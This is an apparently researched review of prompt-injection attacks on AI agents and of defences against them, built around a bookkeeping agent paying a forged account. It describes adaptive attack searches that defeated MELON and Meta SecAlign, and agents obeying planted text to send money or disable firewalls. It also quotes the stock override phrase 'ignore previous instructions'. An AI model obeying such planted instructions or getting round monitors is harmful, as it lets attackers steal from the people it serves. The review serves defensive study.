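Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, replaced the simulated services with real ones. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, and connected it to live test accounts on Slack, WhatsApp, Telegram and Gmail, as well as a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker's goals included forwarding a summary of private emails, turning off the firewall and sending money from the wallet. The table gives the attack success rate for each place where the researchers planted text:

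| Where the text was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

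The group-chat attacks were the simplest in the set. The attacker addressed the agent by name and told it what to do, whereas the emails, documents and tutorials used ten kinds of disguise, such as a fake history of approvals. The simple messages worked because OpenClaw's software gave messages from anyone in the group the same user role as the owner's requests, even when the sender's account had no permission to message the agent privately. It labelled emails and documents as tool results.

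Of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures, 15 were in group chat, so its overall failure rate of 10.7% depends heavily on how many chat cases the researchers included. A company whose agent mostly reads chat would get a very different figure if it weighted the same results to match its own use.

The 100% rate mainly reflects a flaw in OpenClaw, and its developers could probably fix much of it by changing the label. The result is still a warning for the bookkeeping firm, which deliberately gives its finance channel some of the firm's authority. The attackers in this test were unverified group members. A check that only accepted commands from known employees would stop them, but it wouldn't stop a thief using an employee's login.

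### What the developers report

AI developers publish their own results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks, and these show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also retired two older tests, including one called "Connectors", because recent models were scoring near the maximum on them.

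Gray Swan tested the same model on 1,810 attacks saved from its 2026 competitions. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic found that, of all the areas in its safety tests for agents, Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 5.5% to 2.0%, and that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a web browser. Google's models also improved. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 saved attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

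The Gray Swan figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models aren't a reliable way to rank them, because the sets of attacks and the safeguards may differ. Testing with saved attacks can also make a new model look more secure than it is. The competitions that supplied the attacks on GPT-6 Astra ended months before its release, so participants most likely wrote them against older models. Attacks written that way often fail on stronger models. None of the saved attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models in the earlier competition, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

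### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

A thief who fails with one message can send another. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the thief makes 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{200} \approx 0.87$$

or about 87%.

Attempts are independent if each has the same chance of working whatever happened to the others. They are rarely fully independent. If 1% of agents always obeyed a certain message and the other 99% never did, sending it 200 times to one agent would still have only a 1% chance of working.

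According to figures VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% after ten. The measured rate was lower, 78.6%, even after 200 attempts, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

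The calculation can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. An attacker who can see why a message failed will write a better one.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed attack is text written before the tester chose a defence. An adaptive attacker knows or can observe the defence and changes the text to get around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get forbidden answers. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

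One of their methods was an automated search that runs in a loop. A language model proposes several versions of the planted text, the researchers' software tries each one on the defended agent and scores the result, and the model writes new versions based on the best. On AgentDojo, two defences that rearrange the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but the search beat both more than 95% of the time. Against the specially trained Meta SecAlign, the search raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%.

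An attacker who knows how a defence called MELON works can exploit its design. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the material, so MELON blocks it. Given information about this design, the search found text telling the agent to ignore the planted instruction whenever the task was to summarise. The agent then followed the planted instruction only in the first run, and the attack succeeded 95% of the time. When the search was given no information about MELON, it still succeeded 76% of the time.

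The attack texts that succeeded often looked like office procedures. One said that a new company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. A filter that blocked such texts would probably block real procedures too, and an attacker who had read a firm's chat history could imitate its procedures even more closely.

People still did better than the search. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

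The models in those tests are now old, but later work has found the same gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed attacks had low success rates against several defences, including MELON and Meta SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time in tests with a small open model.

*AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attacker that needs no access to the model's internals. Its only feedback is whether each attempt worked, and it makes relatively few attempts, but it still got past many defences more often than fixed attacks did.

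*AutoDojo* also found that defences work best when the user's request specifies exactly what the agent should do. Attacks succeeded far more often when the agent had to get details or actions from material the attacker could reach. For example, "Pay whatever is due" leaves the agent to find the supplier, the amount and the account number in the ledger and the chat.

A failed adaptive attack doesn't show that a defence is sound. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting injections, tested its own models against an automated attacker. In most set-ups the attacker never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

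Developers can adapt too. Nasr and colleagues note that, in earlier work on image recognition, the training methods that produced real robustness generated new attacks as they went along. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, does something similar, which may help explain why OpenAI's recent models resist attacks so much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the leading models have saturated fixed tests since autumn 2025, so those tests can no longer measure the size of the improvement.

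### Which kinds of attack the benchmarks cover

Chang and colleagues compared nine benchmarks to find out which attacks they leave out. They classify each attack along nine dimensions, with two possible values for each. Here is how the thief's message in the finance channel, telling the agent to pay the invoice to a new account, would fit their scheme:

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | The thief's message |
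|---|---|---|
| Source label | Whether the system's policy trusts the source | Trusted |
| Fragmentation | One planted text, or several that work together | One |
| Visibility | Whether the user can see the text | Visible |
| Interpretability | Whether a person can understand it without decoding | Understandable |
| Conditionality | Whether it takes effect only under a stated condition | Unconditional |
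| Agent state | Whether it aims to change memory, skills or settings | No lasting change |
| Topic | Whether it concerns the user's own task | Same topic |
| Intended effect | New actions, or different content in a requested action | Different content |
| Task completion | Whether the attacker wants the user's task to succeed | No, the supplier goes unpaid |

Most of the benchmarks focus on visible, unconditional attacks that use a single readable text and don't alter the agent's memory. The thief's message fits that description, but it also comes from a trusted source and changes only the content of a requested action.

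Nine dimensions with two values each give 512 possible combinations. Testing them all would be impractical, so Chang and colleagues checked pairs of values, such as a trusted source with a conditional instruction. Of the 144 possible pairs, 19 appear in none of the nine benchmarks. Fifteen of those 19 are among the 36 pairs that combine properties that take extra work to build into a test.

Their experiment with 40 AgentDojo cases tested whether such gaps matter. GPT-5.6-Luna had resisted all of the original attacks, but 7 of the 40 rewritten ones (17.5%) succeeded when it had no added defence. The defences gave mixed results on the rewritten cases:

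- **CaMeL**, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions, let through one attack (2.5%), but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks.
- **PromptArmor**, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, let through 7.5% and kept utility at 90%.
- **A small trained detector** also let through 7.5%, but utility fell to 40%.
- **MELON** let through 20%, one more attack than no defence at all.

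The undefended rate of 17.5% comes from only 40 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 32%, and the differences between some defences could be due to chance. But the increase from zero is hard to attribute to chance. Nobody had tuned the new versions against the model by trial and error, and an attacker who did might succeed more often.

### The missing test for trusted sources

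Neither AgentDojo nor the data from Gray Swan's competition specifies whether the material containing the planted text comes from a source the system trusts, so Chang and colleagues had to label the source as unknown for both. They describe DualView as the first benchmark to focus on this question, with attacks in which malicious text gets into trusted sources. Their own 40-case experiment kept the trust settings fixed, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing them either.

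A benchmark could fill this gap by sending the same message from a stranger's account, from the head of purchasing's account, and through a platform that falsifies the sender. It would also need cases in which the agent should obey, because an agent that ignored the finance channel would resist every attack. A firm could then compare the stranger's results with the others to see how much of its protection depends on being able to trust the platform.

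A perfectly forged approval gives the model the same input as a real one, so the attack's success rate is predictable without a test. An agent that correctly pays 95% of approved invoices would also pay 95% of invoices with these forgeries, and training that raised the first figure would also raise the second. The low attack success rates in the system cards therefore don't apply to this attack.

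### How often attacks happen outside tests

Benchmarks measure how often attacks succeed but not how often anyone attempts them. The best count of attempts covers public web pages. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two other search services, which scan for computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387.

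The sites' own operators had written about 81% of the instructions in the main sample, often to deter or detect AI programs that copy their pages. Most of the instructions weren't attempts at theft. The most common template told the model to return random numbers, and others tried to improve a person's or product's reputation. When the researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing these instructions, the models obeyed at most 8% of the time. The highest rate came from smaller models reading plain text, and the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the software preserved the page's structure.

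This count misses attackers who avoid the usual phrases, as the EchoLeak researchers did by never mentioning AI in their email. It also leaves out private chat workspaces and ledgers, which a web crawler can't read, and false records, which contain no phrase to search for. The theft through Grok and the invoice emails that Sublime Security found show that criminals have tried planted instructions, but not how often. A firm can't yet look up how likely someone is to attack its bookkeeping agent through a compromised platform.

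## Can the software around the model contain a compromised platform?

Training can't guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, so several groups of researchers have put ordinary software between the model and its tools that can block planted commands the model would otherwise carry out. The trust label that the firm gave its ledger in advance largely determines whether this software can also stop the bookkeeping agent from paying a thief's account.

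### A planner that never reads the ledger

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores the text in named variables and gives the privileged model only the names. If the bookkeeping agent worked this way, it might pay the supplier as follows:

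1. The finance manager asks the agent to pay the invoice. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the supplier's ledger record. The controller fetches it, stores it as RECORD and reports only that it has done so.
3. The privileged model asks for the account number in RECORD. The controller gives the record to the quarantined model and stores the answer as ACCOUNT.
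4. The privileged model calls the payment tool with ACCOUNT. The controller replaces the name with the actual number and schedules the payment.

Suppose somebody adds a comment to the record, telling AI agents to email the customer list to an outside address. The only model that reads the comment can't send anything. Willison allowed one exception to this separation. The quarantined model may pass along a choice from a fixed list, such as "approved" or "not approved", and the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

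Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and more awkward to use. It also wouldn't stop the comment in the ledger from making the quarantined model report a different account number, which the controller would then put into the payment. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 when they published a system called CaMeL. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) retells their example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes could change the address, even though they couldn't add a step to the task.

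### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL's privileged model writes the task as a short program, in a restricted version of the language Python, before the agent reads any outside data. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = get_invoice(supplier)
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("How much is due?", invoice)
account = ask_quarantined_model("Which account?", invoice)
schedule_payment(amount, account)
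```

A special interpreter runs the program and records which earlier values each new value came from. It would trace the account number to the invoice record, and that record to the ledger. Before running the last line, it checks the firm's policy on payments. The policy might allow the payment if the account number came from a trusted source and require a person's approval otherwise.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that applies similar checks to an agent that chooses its tool calls one at a time. FIDES labels data by source, hides untrusted values from the planning model, and blocks them from reaching sensitive tools.

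Both systems rest on the rule that a result is no more trusted than its least trusted input. Let $\ell(x)$ be the trust level of a value $x$, with 0 for untrusted and 1 for trusted. If the software computes $y$ from $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, then

$$\ell(y) = \min\{\ell(x_1), \ldots, \ell(x_n)\}$$

A sensitive tool sets a minimum level $m_k$ for its $k$-th argument, $a_k$. The call runs only if

$$\ell(a_k) \ge m_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

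The payment tool might require level 1 for the account number but accept level 0 for the payment reference. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reverses the order, ranking trusted data below untrusted data, but the effect is the same because a result takes the highest label among its inputs instead of the lowest. These systems often add a second label for secrecy, which marks a result as secret if any of its inputs is secret.

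The tracking can miss some information leaks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL can miss leaks caused by program steps that don't run. In a simplified version of their example, a program first sets a flag to show that a customer is rich, then clears it only if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the clearing step doesn't run, so CaMeL never marks the flag as derived from the secret balance. A later step can then email someone because the flag is set, which reveals that the balance is high.

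Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used the proof checker Lean to prove its tracking rules correct. In AgentDojo's banking tests, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs rule out mistakes in following a label through a program, but they don't ensure that the label was right at the start.

### Checking the arguments of each call

A firm that builds its agent with common tools may get far less protection than this. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits in June: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a specific call is allowed with the values the model supplies.

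If a firm gave the bookkeeping agent a payment tool, the toolkit would therefore let the agent pay any account with a well-formed number. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this in LangChain with a simulated shop, where a call that redirected the shop's income to an attacker's account went through. Developers can add their own checks. The audit didn't cover what Stripe's remote servers might do.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary software that checks each tool call before it runs. It blocks the call unless the tool is on the firm's list, every restricted argument has an approved value, and any payment is under a set limit. Some calls also need a code that prevents the same payment from going through twice. If the check itself has an error, ScopeGate blocks the call.

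In tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an automated attacker that could read its reasons for refusing. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls in the main control test. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that a simple comparison with the limit doesn't catch. The tests were small, but one was close to the bookkeeping case. In that test, two inexpensive models received a message in the style of business email fraud, and each attempted the unauthorised payout in all 10 trials. ScopeGate refused every attempt because the account wasn't on the approved list.

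Permission to use a tool is also too broad when a person grants it. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a user, Alice, approves a reply her agent has drafted, but her approval covers whatever message the agent sends next. A planted instruction makes the agent send her private data first, which uses up the approval, so the agent can't send her reply. If her approval had covered only the exact reply, the software would have refused to send the private data.

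Mellafe Zuvic requires that no entry on ScopeGate's approved list derive from a model's output, even indirectly, because an attacker who could mislead the model could then also extend the list. This rule helps against planted text, but a thief with a ledger login can extend the list without misleading the model if the firm refreshes it every night by copying account numbers from the ledger. Any account number the thief adds to the ledger will be approved at the next refresh.

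### Letting outside text change the plan

CaMeL's method of planning first works well for a request to pay one invoice, but much less well for "deal with whatever the caterer's email asks for", because the planner can't write the program without knowing what the email says. Applying the label rule to the planner doesn't help either, because everything the planner decides after reading one untrusted value is also untrusted, and the task soon stalls.

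*Trident* (2026), a design from November, addresses this by dividing the work among three models. The first plans and never reads untrusted text. The second reads that text but has no tools. The third writes the rules for the task without seeing the text or the planner's requests. Ordinary software, called the reference monitor, checks everything the three models produce.

The planner learns about the email by asking questions with a limited set of answers, and the monitor counts how much information each answer could carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. A choice among $k$ options carries $\log_2 k$ bits, so asking which of three suppliers sent the invoice costs about 1.58. The firm sets a budget of $\beta$ bits for these answers and $\sigma$ bits for what the planner learns when a call succeeds or fails. With everything else held fixed, an attacker who controls the untrusted text can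 then bring about at most

$$2^{\beta + \sigma}$$

different courses of action, and with both budgets at zero the text can't change the agent's course at all. This bound is proved, but it is loose in practice. In Trident's own harder set of tests, a typical run used at least 24 bits in total, which allows nearly 17 million courses of action. The budgets were also set too high to stop anything in those runs, so the protection came from hiding the text, from the rules and from the user's review.

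The rules matter most for the bookkeeping firm. In Trident's example, the email contains an invoice and a planted line giving new bank details. A rule written in advance permits one payment of up to $5,000, to the account in a supplier record that the company already holds. The agent looks up the caterer, and the monitor takes the account number from the caterer's record. A payment to the account in the email fails because that number did not come from the record.

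This would stop an outsider who emails the bookkeeping firm a false change of bank details. But Trident detects the false email using the supplier record, which a thief with a ledger login would change.

### One payment under two labels

Suppose that thief has replaced the supplier's account number, and the firm runs its agent inside one of these designs.

In the first case, the firm labels the ledger trusted, so $\ell(\text{record}) = 1$ and the account number taken from the record is also at level 1. The payment tool requires level 1, so the $48,200 goes to the thief. CaMeL and FIDES would both allow the payment under such a policy. Trident would fill in its payment rule with the thief's number. The wrong label could also remove a human check. If the payment went beyond the rules for that task, it might still go through without human approval, because Trident's monitor approves a call on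 the user's behalf when all of the call's inputs are trusted and the administrator's overall policy permits it.

If the firm labels the ledger untrusted, the account number is at level 0, so the payment tool rejects it and the thief gets nothing. But the tool would also reject the correct number. Every payment that uses ledger details then needs approval from outside the ledger, and from outside the chat too if the firm distrusts the chat. If the firm pays 60 invoices a week, someone has to confirm 60 account numbers, nearly all of them correct. Willison worried that people learn to click "OK" on such requests as fast as possible. Even a careful employee can't catch the false number by checking the ledger, since the same number appears there.

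The firm has to choose the label before it knows whether anyone has taken over the platform, but finer labels make the choice easier. The firm could trust account numbers that have stayed the same for 90 days and treat more recent changes as untrusted. It would then confirm only a few payments a week, the ones where fraud is most likely. This would catch a thief who edited a number and wanted the money soon, as long as the platform recorded the date of the edit correctly. Someone who controlled the platform could falsify that date and avoid the check.

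The firm could deal with both attackers by keeping a separate list of confirmed account numbers that the ledger can't update. The agent could pay any account on the list without asking, and the thief's number wouldn't be there. The firm would then need checks outside the platform to reliably add a number when a supplier really changes banks.

### What the published guarantees assume

Trident treats every source as untrusted until an administrator declares the whole source trusted. Its paper states that the proofs assume administrators do this only when no attacker can write to the source, and that tools accurately report trusted details, such as an email's sender as recorded by the mail server. A hosted ledger that any employee can edit over the internet shouldn't be declared trusted, because a thief with an employee's login can edit it too.

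Some designs assume that the platform itself is trustworthy. *Secure-CUA* (2026) protects agents that operate websites and other software on a user's behalf. In its tests, the developer of each application is treated as trusted, so a shop's own buttons and field names count as trusted content, while customer reviews and outside advertisements don't. The attacker in these tests can't change the trusted content. This is reasonable protection against a malicious reviewer, but someone who controlled the accounting platform would control the content that the design treats as trusted.

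*Agent-Sentry* makes the opposite choice. It counts a source as trusted only if the company running the agent fully controls it, as an email program controls its own contact list. The firm's hosted chat and ledger would both be untrusted.

This caution may not protect the $48,200. Agent-Sentry first compares a call with the patterns of earlier legitimate work. If that comparison is inconclusive, it checks whether the sensitive values are already on an approved list and came from trusted sources. The thief's account number would fail that check, but the call would then only go to a language model that judges whether it fits the user's request, and paying the supplier does fit. In tests, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of injections that had worked on the unprotected agent and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, but those figures measure how well it stops actions the user didn't ask for.

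According to *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), defences that protect only the agent's plan can still let wrong values into an otherwise legitimate task. The paper describes this as a known limitation and says the usual remedies are rules on particular actions and confirmation by the user.

### Text that becomes trusted by being saved

An agent's own work can also put malicious text into a trusted source, without a break-in. If the agent copies a supplier's email into a file on the firm's computer and a later task reads that file, the email's text now comes from a place the firm trusts. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) call this a stored injection and built *DualView* to prevent it. Their attacks are the ones that Chang and colleagues singled out because they get malicious text into trusted sources.

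DualView keeps two versions of the agent's surroundings. In the agent's version, a symbol replaces each piece of untrusted text, and the symbol remains after the agent writes the text to a file and reads it back. In the other version, people and ordinary programs get the original text. DualView sends each tool call to the right version and synchronizes the two. It runs as an add-on to OpenClaw, the agent that Zhao and colleagues attacked through group chat. Kim and colleagues report that in tests it blocked every attack, including the stored ones, and that the agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did without protection.

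Trident similarly treats anything an earlier task wrote as untrusted at the start of the next one. Either design could stop a false note in the bookkeeping agent's memory from passing for the firm's own guidance, provided the message behind the note came from a source the firm had labelled untrusted. Neither can stop the thief's edit to the ledger from passing as genuine. The agent took no part in that edit, so its software has no record of untrusted text entering the ledger.

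### The cost in usefulness

The main objection to strict designs is that they protect an agent by preventing it from doing its job. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that a simple rule can stop many leaks. As soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, the rule takes away every tool that planted text could cause it to misuse. If the ledger is untrusted, the bookkeeping agent would lose its payment tool as soon as it looked up what to pay.

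Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, measured a related problem that most security tests miss. They asked models to list the universities in a document where they had planted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answered "California" had obeyed the planted text. One that included Stanford in its list had correctly used the text as data, and one that left Stanford out had ignored the text. Most security tests would count the last two results as equally secure.

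In 252 scenarios with tools, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI never obeyed the planted text, but they ignored it in 27% to 47% of cases where the task required them to use it. The 70-billion-parameter model trained with SecAlign obeyed the text 2% of the time and ignored it 68%. A bookkeeping agent that ignores text in this way could overlook a real approval.

Hermon and colleagues tested models and ways of training them, so their figures don't apply directly to CaMeL, FIDES or Trident. But those systems also prevent agents from completing some tasks. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Agent-Sentry's paper cites another benchmark, AgentDyn, on which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks.

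Trident's researchers tested several designs on 45 tasks of their own, nearly all of which require the agent to read something before it can settle its plan. The first figure in each cell is for GPT-4.1 and the second for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Design | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed if the user approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% / 58.9% | 68.1% / 12.9% |
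| CaMeL | 9.8% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% / 3.3% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| FIDES, user can approve exceptions | 36.6% / 75.2% | 6.5% / 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% / 64.4% | 4.1% / 3.4% |

CaMeL's policy can block a call just because it depends on untrusted data, even when the call contains nothing from the attacker. This happened in 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1.

The designers' best reply, in the last two rows, is that an agent can recover much of its usefulness if the software lets a little outside information through and refers doubtful calls to a person. Trident asked for approval about once per run, and no attack in this set succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. Its researchers read 48 of its failed runs and found that only one failed because the planner needed text that Trident was hiding. Most of the others failed because of ordinary mistakes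 by the models. Trident is slower than an agent with no defence and costs $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with less than $0.05. The researchers chose older models because these attacks could still fool them, so a firm using a newer one would gain less protection against planted commands than the table suggests.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) defends such designs more modestly. It accepts that a model or a person must still make some decisions, and argues that good software presents these as narrow, well-defined choices instead of a page of text that an attacker wrote. For the firm, "Is this the supplier's account?" is much easier to answer well than "Is anything wrong with this task?"

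Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) let even more through in *Twin Agent*. One agent reads everything and sends a short hint about what to do next to a second agent, which has the tools. They report that this keeps most of the agent's usefulness, and expect it to be safe because attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts. That may hold for commands, but false data can be very short. An international bank account number has at most 34 characters, and a hint must be able to include one if the agent is to pay anyone.

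How much usefulness to give up depends on what a mistake costs. Hermon and colleagues work this out for software that must either use a suspicious piece of text or drop it. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the text is malicious, $C_{\text{sec}}$ the cost of acting on it if it is, and $C_{\text{fid}}$ the cost of dropping it if it isn't. Dropping it is the better choice when

$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}$$

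If a wrongly blocked payment costs the firm a $300 late fee and a fraudulent one costs $48,200, the threshold for blocking is a fraud risk of about 0.6%, or 1 in 160. The risk is very likely lower than that for an account number the firm has paid for six years, so blocking the payment would cost more than it saves. If someone changed the number last night, the risk may well be above the threshold. The formula leaves out the option of asking someone, which for a changed number usually costs much less than either mistake.

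## What checks still work when the platform itself gives false information?

Before the bookkeeping agent sends a payment to a changed account number, someone at the firm could phone the supplier at the number in the signed contract. This is an out-of-band check, which confirms information through a channel that doesn't depend on the platform being checked. It works against both a thief with a ledger login and someone who controls the whole accounting platform, because neither can change what the supplier says on the phone. Other measures can make a break-in less likely, delay a bad payment or help the firm recover, but most fail against at least one kind of attacker.

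### Limiting what a stolen token can do

The bookkeeping agent has to read supplier records but rarely has a reason to change them. If the firm gives the connector a read-only ledger token, a thief who copies it can look up account numbers but can't change them. The firm can also store the chat token for posting separately from the one for reading, so a thief who gets one doesn't automatically get the other.

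IDPro, an association for people who manage digital identities, recommends that developers consider tokens that are short-lived, narrow in scope and bound to one client. A client-bound token works only for a program that can prove it holds a particular secret key, so a copied token is useless without that key. The attackers in the Drift theft used stolen tokens for at least ten days. Client binding would have made that harder, although an attacker with deep access to a vendor's systems may be able to copy the keys too.

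*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job is complete. For high-impact actions, it recommends issuing a credential only when it is needed. The bookkeeping agent would then hold a payment credential only from the finance manager's request until it had paid the invoice. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, similarly recommends tokens that work for a single workflow.

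These limits take some work to set up, and a payment run will occasionally stop because a token has expired. They restrict someone who steals a token, but not someone who logs in as an employee with editing rights. Because the accounting platform enforces the limits on its own tokens, someone who controls the platform can ignore them.

The agent makes the false payment with its own valid credentials, so the thief doesn't need to steal a token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. OWASP adds that agents can combine tools in ways that get around the restrictions on each one. Here, an agent with one token that can only read the ledger and another that can only make payments has enough access to pay the thief.

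Connectors need a different precaution. The organisation can install one version and stay on it until someone has inspected the next. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a list of approved tools and versions and checking it regularly. A firm that had stayed on version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have avoided the line of code that copied its email. But someone has to review each update, which delays security fixes. The method also doesn't work for connectors that run on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can change the code at any time.

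### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits which powers an agent can have at once. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta advises developers to let an agent do at most two of these things in one session:

- process untrustworthy input
- access sensitive systems or private data
- change anything or communicate externally

An agent that needs to do all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

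The bookkeeping agent has access to the firm's accounts and can make payments. Whether it also processes untrustworthy input depends on whether the firm trusts its chat and its ledger. If the firm trusts both, the rule allows the agent to pay without supervision, and the $48,200 goes to the thief. One of Meta's own examples, an email assistant that stays within the rule by reading only messages from "trustworthy senders", has the same weakness, because a friend whose account an attacker has hijacked would still count as trustworthy. If the firm doesn't trust its platforms, a person has to approve every payment.

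Splitting the work between sessions doesn't solve this. If one session read the ledger and drafted the payment, and a second session sent it without reading the ledger, the draft would still contain the thief's account number.

Meta designed the rule to prevent the worst effects of planted commands, and describes it as a supplement to other precautions. It works well against an outsider, whose text the firm would readily label untrustworthy.

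### Confirming a new account number

A phone call to a supplier only works as a check if the attacker couldn't have supplied the number. Someone who can change the supplier's bank details in the ledger can usually change the contact details too, so an employee who looks up the number there might reach the thief. The number should come from a signed contract, or from an earlier record stored where the ledger login doesn't work. The employee should also place the call, because anyone can ring the firm and claim to be the supplier.

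The firm can't call about all 60 invoices it pays each week, so it should keep confirmed accounts in a separate list, which the ledger can't update, and call only about accounts that aren't on the list. Bank statements are a better starting point for the list than the ledger, which the thief may already have changed. If an account has received a supplier's payments for six years without a complaint, it is almost certainly the right one.

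After that, if three suppliers a month change banks and each call takes ten minutes, the firm spends half an hour a month on calls. Some payments will be late because a supplier doesn't answer. The check can also fail if the attacker has hijacked the supplier's phone line or a dishonest employee there confirms the false account. Both require a second attack on a different company.

### What the bank can check

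Some banks compare the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. UK banks introduced this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. Payment providers in the euro area have had to offer a similar one since October 2025, though a business that sends payments in batches can opt out.

Comparing the supplier's name with the name on the bank account is inexpensive and uses information from outside the ledger. But the agent would normally take the supplier's name from the same record as the account number, so a thief with editing rights could change both to match the thief's own account. The firm can prevent this by storing the correct name with its list of confirmed accounts. The check will also raise some false alarms, since many companies trade under one name and bank under another.

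Payment limits restrict how much the firm can lose. If the bank refuses any payment from the agent above $10,000, a person has to release a $48,200 payment. A thief who knows the limit could split that amount into five false invoices of $9,640 each, so the firm also needs a daily limit and a cap on payments to any new account.

The firm should set these limits at the bank. A limit in the system prompt is an instruction the model may fail to follow. An attacker who controls the accounting platform can change any limit stored on it. The Binance attackers started transfers outside the normal withdrawal process, so a limit that applied only to that process wouldn't have stopped them.

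A delay gives people time to notice a mistake. The bank might hold the first payment to any new account for two days and text the account details to the finance manager. Without that message, the delay would help very little, because the supplier wouldn't complain until the invoice was overdue. The delay would also make the firm pay some new suppliers late.

### Approvals that the platform can't forge

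The agent currently accepts the chat platform's word for who approved an invoice. The firm could instead have the head of purchasing's phone sign each approval:

1. The phone creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the firm gives the public key to the agent's software directly, not through the chat.
2. To approve an invoice, the head of purchasing confirms a short text on the phone that states the supplier, the invoice number, the amount and the account to pay.
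3. The phone uses the private key to compute a signature, a code that is valid only for that exact text.
4. The chat platform carries the text and the signature to the agent.
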